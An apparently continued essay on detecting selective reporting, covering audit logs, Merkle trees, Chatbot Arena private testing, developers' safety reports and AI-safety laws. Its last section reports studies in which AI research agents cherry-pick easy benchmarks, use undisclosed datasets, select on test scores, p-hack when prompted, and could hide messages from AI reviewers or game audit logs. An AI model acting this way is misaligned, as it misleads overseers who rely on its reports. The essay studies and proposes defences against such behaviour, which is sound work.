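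Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* reports that, in one group of settlements, the SEC said gaps in the firms' records had probably deprived it of relevant messages in its investigations. Employees at several levels of authority had communicated off-channel, so firms could not rely on managers alone to stop the practice.

The January 2025 cases against nine investment advisers and three brokers may have been the last large group, as White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* predicted. The SEC's current leadership has disowned the campaign, arguing in April 2026 that the cases identified no direct harm to investors. That argument is weak on its own, because the firms failed to keep the messages that might have revealed harm. But nobody has shown that the missing messages contained much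 evidence of harm.

The SEC now plans to relax the rules. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* reports that the agency calls its planned changes for both brokers and advisers "deregulatory". It adds that brokers have had to keep messages about their "business as such" since 1961, although the SEC has never defined the phrase. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave October 2026 as the target date for the proposal on advisers. Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it could issue a proposal soon. Until the SEC adopts new rules, firms still have to keep these messages.

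### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An administrator with enough access to a firm's computers could alter both a record and its audit trail. Cryptography can let outsiders detect such changes without trusting the administrator.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces one of 256 bits. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

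A toy version shows the effect. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits, starting from a fingerprint of 3:

| Entry | Original value | Fingerprint | Altered value | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 33 | 12 | 33 |
| Second | 47 | 78 | 74 | 05 |
| Third | 40 | 86 | 40 | 75 |

Changing the second entry also changes the last fingerprint, so anyone with a copy of the original fingerprint, 86, can detect the alteration. In the toy version, a cheat could restore the 86 by also changing the third entry to 51. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change with SHA-256.

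The owner of the log has to give the latest fingerprint to outsiders, for example by publishing it every evening. Otherwise the owner could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain undetected. A published fingerprint also proves that the entries it covers existed by that date. But the owner can still rewrite the day's entries before publishing the fingerprint, or never make an entry.

An outsider needs every later entry to check an old one against the latest fingerprint. A Merkle tree makes the check faster by combining fingerprints in pairs. With eight entries, the computer calculates a fingerprint for each, then combines the eight into four, then two, then a single fingerprint called the root, which the owner publishes.

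To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the owner supplies the entry and three fingerprints: one for the fourth entry, one for the first pair and one for the last four entries. The outsider combines them in order and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end. A log with this property is called append-only.

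### Certificate Transparency

The best-known public logs of this kind protect web browsing. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real website, and many organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue one for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

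1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to include the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority supplies these promises with the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack them.
4. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and publishes a signed root.
5. Website owners, or services acting for them, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

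If a log's operator deleted a certificate, the operator could no longer prove that the new tree contained the old one. The operator could instead show different trees to different people, but they would discover this by comparing roots.

An authority could secretly issue a certificate that nobody submits to the logs, and every log would still pass every check. Browsers create an incentive to log certificates by rejecting unlogged ones, so an attacker gains little from a secret certificate.

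Audit trails do not easily prevent selective reporting, because a sender can benefit by never showing anyone a negative test. Receivers have to refuse results from any test that the sender did not log beforehand, as medical journal editors did with trials registered after enrolment began.

### Twenty sealed plans

Logging in advance can still fail if the entries are secret. A researcher who fears that rivals will steal an idea may publish only the fingerprint of her plan, after adding a random string to the plan so that nobody can discover its contents by guessing. When she later reveals the plan and the string, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that she wrote the plan before publishing the fingerprint and has not changed it since.

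Suppose she seals 20 plans for 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist. There is a 64% chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level, as with the 20 jelly bean colours. She unseals the plan for a significant test and never mentions the other 19. With 45 plans, she would have a 90% chance of at least one significant result.

A researcher can mislead by revealing only some of her sealed plans, even if the time stamp is genuine, the revealed plan is unaltered and the result is accurate. Sometimes this doesn't require luck. For example, a forecaster who seals all 32 possible sequences of five daily rises and falls in a share price can always unseal a perfect forecast.

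A registry closes this gap if it publicly numbers every entry and lists it under the researcher's name from the start. Readers can then see that she has unsealed one plan out of 20, and they can ask about the other 19 or demand stronger evidence. Requiring a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20, reduces the chance of any false success among the 20 to just under 5%. The plans can stay secret in the meantime, because this correction depends only on how many there are.

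The numbering has to cover every plan the researcher controls. If she and four colleagues register four plans each, readers will see one success out of four and calculate a 19% chance of at least one false positive, but the chance across the team's 20 plans is 64%. A researcher could also spread her plans across several registries that do not share their lists.

### How to look for missing entries

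Receivers cannot prove from a log alone that it is complete, but they can compare it with something outside the sender's control:

| Method | How it could reveal an unrecorded test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording at a chokepoint | Every test passes through a machine or organisation that keeps its own log | Tests that take another route |
| Metering inputs | The sender used more materials or machine time than the logged tests needed | Tests that use too little to notice |
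| Reconciliation with third-party records | An invoice or bank payment has no matching entry | Tests that involve no outsider, or one who helps to hide them |
| Surprise inspection | An inspector finds a test under way, or results that are not in the log | Tests whose traces are gone before the inspector arrives |

Stock exchanges are a natural place to check whether brokers' records are complete. Exchanges and brokers both report orders to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so an order missing from a broker's reports can turn up in an exchange's. Such a record can be expensive. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the database, partly because of persistent cost overruns. Earlier changes had helped to cut its projected annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The database also omits everything that happens before an order, including an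 investment manager's tests of strategies on past prices.

Metering works best when inputs are expensive and little goes to waste. US rules require doctors who run drug trials to account for their supply of the drug, which makes it harder to treat extra patients off the record. But suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 cheap test kits a year and normally spoils 5% of them. The number spoiled will vary by about seven from year to year by chance alone, so nobody would notice if the laboratory ran four hidden tests and recorded the kits as spoiled.

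Reconciliation is routine in finance. Brokers must keep their bank statements, which examiners can compare with the brokers' own books. Private messages are also stored on both people's phones, so a copy survives unless both people delete theirs.

Surprise inspections are better at catching habitual omissions from the record than isolated ones. Suppose an inspector visits a laboratory on five of its 250 working days, chosen at random. If the laboratory runs unrecorded tests on 50 days, there is a 68% chance that at least one visit falls on one of them. If it runs only four unrecorded tests, each on a different day, the chance is 8%, yet hiding four negative results is enough to make one positive result misleading. Whether an 8% risk deters the laboratory depends on the penalty, as it does for unregistered trials.

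A record can be useful even if it might be incomplete. Suppose the receiver in the opening example thinks there is a 90% chance that these checks would have kept every test on the log, and a 10% chance that the company could have tested up to five times in secret. A log with a single positive test then justifies a belief of 0.77 that the product is good, close to the 0.80 justified by proof that the log is complete. If the receiver has only 50% confidence in the checks, the belief is 0.67.

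The receiver also has to interpret a complete record. Liu and colleagues classified the reasons their nine researchers gave for leaving results out. In 29% of instances, the researchers had preferred the results they wanted, but in 31% they had decided that the omitted analysis was incorrect, and in 10% it gave much the same answer as the reported one. The sample is too small to show how common these reasons are elsewhere. Still, someone who finds 20 abandoned analyses in a log cannot tell which were faulty and which only gave unwelcome results unless the researcher recorded a reason for dropping each one. A reason is easier to believe if the researcher recorded it before seeing the result.

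## How AI developers report their own tests

AI developers test their models before release and publish many of the results themselves. The sender is the developer, or an outside researcher reporting on a model, and the receivers include customers, regulators and other researchers. Developers want high scores on tests of general ability, because these help sell a model, and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because high ones can delay its release.

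### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the match-ups between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and reveal only the score of the one they released. It counted 27 private variants tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images brings Meta's total to 43. The paper's conference abstract describes a developer that tested 27 variants and made one public, which ranked second.

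The effect on scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants average 1,200 points and who publishes only the best. In a summary of their findings, they put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, but in the main text they put it at about 50 points from 20. Arena, which operates the site, replied that these figures depend on the simulation's assumption about how much variants differ. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

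Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, points out that the variant with the highest score may be a better model or may just have been lucky with its voters. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 11, which is about right for 1,000 votes. The best of 20 variants will then score about 43 points above average, 33 because it is better and 10 because it was lucky. As new votes come in, its lead will fall to about 33 points.

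The operators say that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. That is a good defence if the public gets the model that earned the score. But Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they had to add the downloadable version separately.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The operators objected that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It probably is, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from it. With 27 identical copies and 1,000 votes for each, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

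Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, as the paper acknowledges. According to the paper, only some developers knew about private testing. The operators reply that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that their policy has been public since March 2024. But they also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy was unclear.

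Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators object that this benchmark uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to their site. If it does, new votes will not remove the advantage developers gain from training on the data.

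Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), has been in force since April 2026. Developers can still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If they release one, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model, but once Arena starts testing a public one, it continues the test and publishes the score.

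This accounts for luck but leaves the other variants' scores hidden. Willison argues that those scores would help people judge how good a developer is at building models. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Developers might test less if they had to publish everything, as happens in the earlier models of disclosure mandates. But the site could easily enforce either rule, because every test passes through its computers.

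### When another run costs pennies

Outside researchers also run experiments on AI models, for example to see whether they share human biases. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices that a researcher could adjust until the desired result appears, and proposes a template for fixing them in advance. The main ones are:

| Choice | How it can produce the desired result | What the template fixes |
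|---|---|---|
| Model | Try several and report the one that shows the effect | The exact version of each model |
| Prompt | Reword the question until the expected answer appears | The full text, word for word |
| Sampling settings | Change how random the answers are, or run the model again | The settings, random seeds and limit on retries |
| Parsing | Decide afterwards how to count refusals and unclear answers | The rules for excluding answers, and the scoring instructions if another model does the scoring |
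| Analysis | Calculate many measures and report the best | The main outcome, the statistical test and how to interpret it |

To show how much choices of method matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She combined nine models, three background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. Depending on which versions they reported, a researcher could have argued that AI models are prone to anchoring, immune to it or biased in the opposite direction.

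Testing several models doesn't solve the problem if the researcher can choose which to report. Suppose each of nine models independently has a 30% chance of appearing to show an effect. Three models named in advance will all show it 2.7% of the time, but at least three of the nine will show it 54% of the time. The template therefore requires researchers to list every model they will use to check robustness and report them all.

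Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. But even with pre-registration, a researcher can try hundreds of versions, register the best one and run it again. A result that was due to luck probably won't appear again, but one that depends on a particular wording probably will.

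The template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and to confirm that they have not started collecting data for the registered experiment. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can lie about this. Because experiments on models cost little, researchers can instead register all 2,430 versions and publish all the results, which would be unaffordable with human participants.

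*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier proposal for models that predict outcomes. Researchers train these models on some of their data and should test them only once on the rest, which gives them a natural point at which to register. Under the proposal, they would register the question, the data and the measure of success before training, then register again before the final test. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times, mainly because few posts are. When predicting the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

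Experiments on AI behaviour have no final test that researchers can hold back. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises a similar problem for research on natural language processing, which often reuses existing datasets. If researchers had to register before anyone collected the data, each dataset would support only one registered study.

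*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in tests of whether AI models are safe. It reports a pre-registered study of scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps, and lists 29 choices that could affect the analysis. The study found that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolds on safety.

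### What developers' safety reports leave out

Developers usually publish a report with each major model, and many of these reports describe tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a standard for describing these tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

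No test in the Gemini report met, even partially, more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it. The best-scoring Opus 4 test met 11 of 23, and one o3 test met 11 of 20. None of the reports specified what result would have disproved its conclusions, so readers could not tell whether the developer had set the standard before or after seeing the scores.

The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, which made it harder to see how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

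OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, in which the models had to choose one correct answer to each question. When the test's designers later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The designers published this harder format after OpenAI's report, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier one to hide progress. But a developer could hide progress by choosing a test too easy to reveal it.

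A developer can also choose when to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing both before and after adding safeguards. If a developer reports only that the finished model refuses dangerous requests, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer them or has learned to refuse. The difference matters if people can download the model, because they may be able to remove the safeguards.

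Even an accurate test result can lead readers to conclude more than it proves. Suppose testers try 500 times to provoke a harmful answer and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and representative, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers in a million similar attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers state what their results can support, and that they register the types of harm, sampling method and decision criteria before deciding whether to release the model.

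Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open, so other developers' reports were probably less informative. The three reports date from spring 2025, and later ones may be better. But a report could meet every item on the STREAM checklist and still leave out an unfavourable test, because the checklist covers only how developers describe the tests they include. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for organising published results, has the same limitation. The paper warns that developers may present a high score for complete documentation as proof of good testing.

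### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and several American states now impose duties on developers of the most capable models, but none requires them to publish a list of every test they ran.

| Law | Which tests developers must run | Which results they must report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations of models that pose a systemic risk, including attempts to make them fail | Documentation for regulators, including evaluation results | Independent evaluation under a voluntary code, with exceptions |
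| California SB 53 | Those in the developer's own published framework | Public summaries of the risk assessments under that framework, with results | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Annual audit from 2028 |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four that directly requires testing. Developers who sign its voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk, and normally to have independent evaluators test the model too.

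The American laws require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must summarise the assessments it made under the framework and their results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York's requirements for frameworks and reports are identical to California's.

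A developer cannot report only the favourable assessments, but it can decide how much detail to include. It also doesn't have to report a pilot test that was not part of an assessment under the framework. Suppose it tries five ways of questioning a model in a pilot, finds dangerous knowledge with one of them and uses another for the official assessment. Its summary could be accurate without mentioning the pilot.

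The ban on false or misleading statements might cover that omission, much as the half-truth rule does in securities law. But California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The penalties are also small for a company that spends billions on its models. The committee gives California's maximum as $1 million, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same maximum for a first violation in Illinois and New York, rising to $3 million for later ones.

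Some assessments never become public. Under the California Legislature's text of the bill, a California developer that assesses the risks of using a model inside the company must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the committee's analysis, these summaries are confidential, so the regulator can learn from them, but customers can't infer anything from not seeing one.

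### Does the law reward not testing?

Under the American laws, a developer can benefit from promising few tests. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, notes that developers must publish the results of the assessments "they conduct". A developer whose framework commits it to ten demanding tests risks more embarrassing results and more broken promises than one whose framework is vague.

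A developer has less freedom to drop a test once it is in the framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an Illinois developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. Dropping a test after a worrying pilot would therefore draw attention to the test, and the developer might risk a finding of willful blindness. Neither problem would arise under the framework rules if the developer had never promised the test.

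The EU's evaluation requirement prevents developers from skipping testing entirely, at least for the models it covers. As with other duties to test, developers could still choose a weak test, such as a virology test too easy to show a difference between o3 and o1.

Developers will probably keep testing their models' abilities under the laws, because they need those tests to improve the models. The laws are more likely to affect tests that serve only to reveal a danger. A developer can run those informally, outside the framework, and learn the result without having to publish it.

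### What an auditor could add

An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could discover what readers of the public report could not, such as that the developer never ran a promised test or left a bad result out of its summary. California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of New York's law also required audits.

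Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Skadden says it covers compliance with the whole law and the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will examine models' risks and safeguards. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law's wording and interprets the audit more narrowly, as covering only compliance with the section on frameworks.

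An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would confirm that the developer ran the test it promised and reported the result, even if the test was too weak to detect the model's risks. An auditor who examined those risks could point out the weakness.

Crowell & Moring adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor and could look for a lenient one, much as a bond issuer can shop for a credit rating. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but not the full report, so it could also leave findings out.

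*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators control what they publish. Developers could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information and let it publish without their approval. *Embedded Assessments* warns that developers may be less willing to volunteer for such detailed scrutiny, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

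## Logging the investigations of AI agents

AI developers' safety reports describe investigations of AI models, but models also carry out investigations themselves, as agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running code or starting sub-agents. A company can ask an agent whether a product works and get a report an hour later. The agent is then the sender, and the overseer, the person who acts on the report, is the receiver. The agent may have tried many analyses that the report does not mention.

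### How research agents choose what to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have met it in its training data, and looked for four failures:

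| Failure | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of varying difficulty and ask for four | When it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers if it could see earlier scores, and 18% if it could not |
| Training on the test data | Mislabel 20% or 30% of the test examples, which limits an honest score to about 80% or 70% | No sign of this, but both systems sometimes used smaller or invented datasets without disclosing it |
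| Reporting the more flattering metric | Offer two equally good metrics and add errors that lower one of them | No sign of this, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions mentioned first |
| Selecting after seeing test results | Reverse the test scores of good and bad candidates | Both systems favoured high test scores |

The undisclosed datasets affected the results. In four of its 20 runs on mislabelled data, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 97% or more, well above what a fair test could have produced.

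To measure whether a system selected studies by their test scores, Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. Researchers should choose between methods using only training and validation data, so the team left those scores unchanged and reversed the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

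| Share of 200 trials in which the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best candidate on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| The worst candidate | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The designers had let the component that picks the winning method see the test results, though nobody had told either system to cherry-pick. Even if five methods are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 71.7% on average on 1,000 test examples. Designers could prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

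### Whether pressure makes agents p-hack

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They used four models and five prompts, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Agents openly encouraged to p-hack supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible.

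An AI agent may refuse a blunt request but comply when the same request is worded more respectably. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, re-analyse four political science datasets that showed little or no effect. When asked directly for significant results, both agents refused, citing misconduct. When the prompt presented the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, they systematically tried different versions of the analysis. The estimates grew most where the study's design left the most room for choice.

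In another experiment, a stated belief was enough to skew what agents reported. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing views on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report positive effects, and those with anti-immigration views negative ones. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with such views who had analysed the same data.

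The logs show that opposing agents got almost the same results in their first ten models. Their results diverged as they used earlier ones to decide what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Readers would have struggled to notice this from the reports, since an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers found none in 31 of a sample of 40.

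Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question but found that giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods without changing their average estimates or conclusions. They used newer AI models and did not require each agent to fit 100 statistical models and pick one, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. When the researchers explicitly told the agents to look for supporting results, one of the two, Claude Code, declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed.

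### What the log has to contain

An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out of it, so the software that carries out the agent's actions should write the log instead. A workable system has five steps:

1. Before opening the data, the agent files a plan with the question, the main analysis, the expected number of attempts and the result that would count as support. The software records the time.
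2. When the agent asks to read a file, send a query, use a tool or run an experiment, the software records the request before carrying it out.
3. The software records the output before the agent sees it, including errors and cancelled runs.
4. Sub-agents work through the same software, and their entries identify the agent that started them.
5. Each result in the final report links to the entry that produced it. Beside it, the software prints the number of attempts at the same question and what each one found.

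The log should also contain the instructions people gave the agent, because those instructions may pressure it to p-hack. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing prompts along with code and data. A hash chain can protect the entries from later changes, but the log is complete only if the agent cannot access the data without being logged.

A plan is useful because agents often depart from it. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it fitted 53 on average. On average, Codex fitted about as many models as it had planned, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. The extra models may have been sensible checks, but an overseer can find out only by looking at them.

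Attempts are harder to count than actions. An agent can write one script that fits 100 models and prints only the best, and the software would record this as a single action. Whoever runs the agent can prevent this by keeping the outcome data on a separate server that evaluates one analysis per request.

### One finding and its log

Suppose an agent has to find out whether the product in the five-test example is good. It plans one test but runs five, two of them through a sub-agent, and reports truthfully that the product tested positive. The overseer opens the log:

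| Time | Entry | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Plan: one test | 0.50 |
| 09:10 | Test 1: negative | 0.20 |
| 09:20 | Test 2: negative | 0.06 |
| 09:30 | Test 3, by the sub-agent: negative | 0.015 |
| 09:40 | Test 4, by the sub-agent: negative | 0.004 |
| 09:50 | Test 5: positive | 0.015 |

A naive overseer who saw only the report would have put the probability at 0.80, and a sophisticated one at 0.60. With the log, both put it at 0.015. If the software had not recorded the sub-agent's work, both would have seen two negative results and one positive, and put the probability at 0.20.

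A count of attempts without their results is less useful. Suppose the overseer learns from the report only that the agent made five attempts. If she knows that the agent stops at its first positive, she can work out that the other four were negative. If the agent always runs five tests and then picks a positive one to report, she knows only that at least one was positive, and her belief stays at 0.60. Seeing that three of the five were positive would justify a belief of 0.80, the same as a positive result from a single honest test.

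### How much an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues tested whether logs help an auditor who does not know what to look for in a particular project. They assembled 200 projects for each of the four failures, half with the failure and half without. Some failures were too rare to study, so the team planted them. An AI model then judged each project, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

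| Failure | Caught from paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on the test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting after seeing test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time overall when given only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when given logs and code. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code for research by AI systems.

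That accuracy is good enough to decide which projects deserve a closer look, but not to establish that a particular project selected its results. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 projects selected their results after seeing test scores. With logs and code, the auditor would flag 67 of those and 243 of the others, so only 22% of the flagged projects would have selected their results. With the paper alone, the figure would be 12%, barely better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random.

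Bertran and colleagues also had a model audit the full transcript of every run. The model rejected 57% of the runs with the prompt that most strongly encouraged p-hacking and 23% of those with a neutral prompt. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. An auditor who judges one run at a time can't object to a sound analysis, even if the agent chose it for its result.

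### Cheap attempts on machines that someone controls

A large clinical trial costs millions of dollars, but an agent working for Miao and colleagues fitted models for about 1.6 cents each. At that price, a sender has no reason to stop before getting the desired result. Registering a plan also offers little protection if the sender has already run 100 analyses for $1.68.

Selective reporting by AI agents can be easier to detect than selective reporting in medicine. An agent's attempts pass through the software that runs it, the service that supplies the model and the computer that holds the data, and one operator may control all three. A trial registry has to wait for a sponsor to submit results, whereas the operator's log contains each result as soon as the attempt ends.

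This advantage disappears if some attempts are made outside the submitted log. A user could start 20 sessions and hand over the complete log of the best one, or experiment first with a downloaded model on a home computer. A company that runs all its agents on its own servers can count attempts across sessions for each question and dataset, but a journal that receives one log can't do this unless the owner of the data or the supplier of the model has kept count.

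### Selection without extra attempts

An agent may be able to predict which analysis will give the desired answer without running any others. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict, from a description of an analysis, whether it would find a positive effect of immigration. Given one analysis that found a positive effect and one that did not, the program would rank the first as more likely to find one about 92% of the time. An agent that predicted this well could choose a favourable analysis at the first attempt, and the log would contain nothing suspicious. Some agents may have the answer before they start. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents that recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

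Recording an agent's written reasoning can help explain its choice of method. In the logs that Miao and colleagues collected, an anti-immigration agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent with much the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and tried another method. But an agent may not write down everything that affects its choice.

A log of attempts also does not reveal when a conclusion does not follow from the results. Balani and Panda gave a model finished results to interpret, so it could not search through analyses for a preferred result. When they told it to look only for weaknesses, it cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, according to an AI judge. With a neutral prompt, it never did. The agent's plan therefore has to include a rule for drawing a conclusion from the results, and the overseer has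 to check that the agent applied it. Claude Code's conclusions changed so much in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues because it tended to leave this rule out of its plans.

### Logs that nobody has time to read

Bertran and colleagues, who allowed up to 250 messages per run, consider a full human review impractical. At ten seconds a message, a person would need 42 minutes to read a run of that length and more than 3,400 hours to read 4,946 of them.

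If another model summarises the logs, the overseer depends on what that model includes, so the summary can be selective too. The summariser may also share the agent's blind spots. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four models audited. Luo and colleagues note that human authors have influenced AI reviewers by hiding messages in their papers, and worry that research agents could learn similar tricks.

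Random audits reduce this dependence. If an agent reports selectively in 10% of its investigations, a person who reads 30 complete logs chosen at random has a 96% chance of reading at least one of those logs. If it does so in 1% of them, the chance is 26%. The auditor still has to recognise the selective reporting, but unlike a laboratory inspector, she can go back to work that ended months ago. Because many users run the same model, a pattern of selective reporting in one company's logs is a reason to check the other users' logs.

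Audits could backfire if developers train agents on the results. An agent rewarded for a tidy log could learn to merge many attempts into one script, to label unwelcome analyses as debugging, or to settle on an analysis before running anything. Penalising agents for making many attempts would also discourage useful checks, much as a disclosure mandate can discourage testing. Developers can limit the damage by penalising an agent for leaving results out of its report, however many attempts it made, and by keeping some audits out of training.

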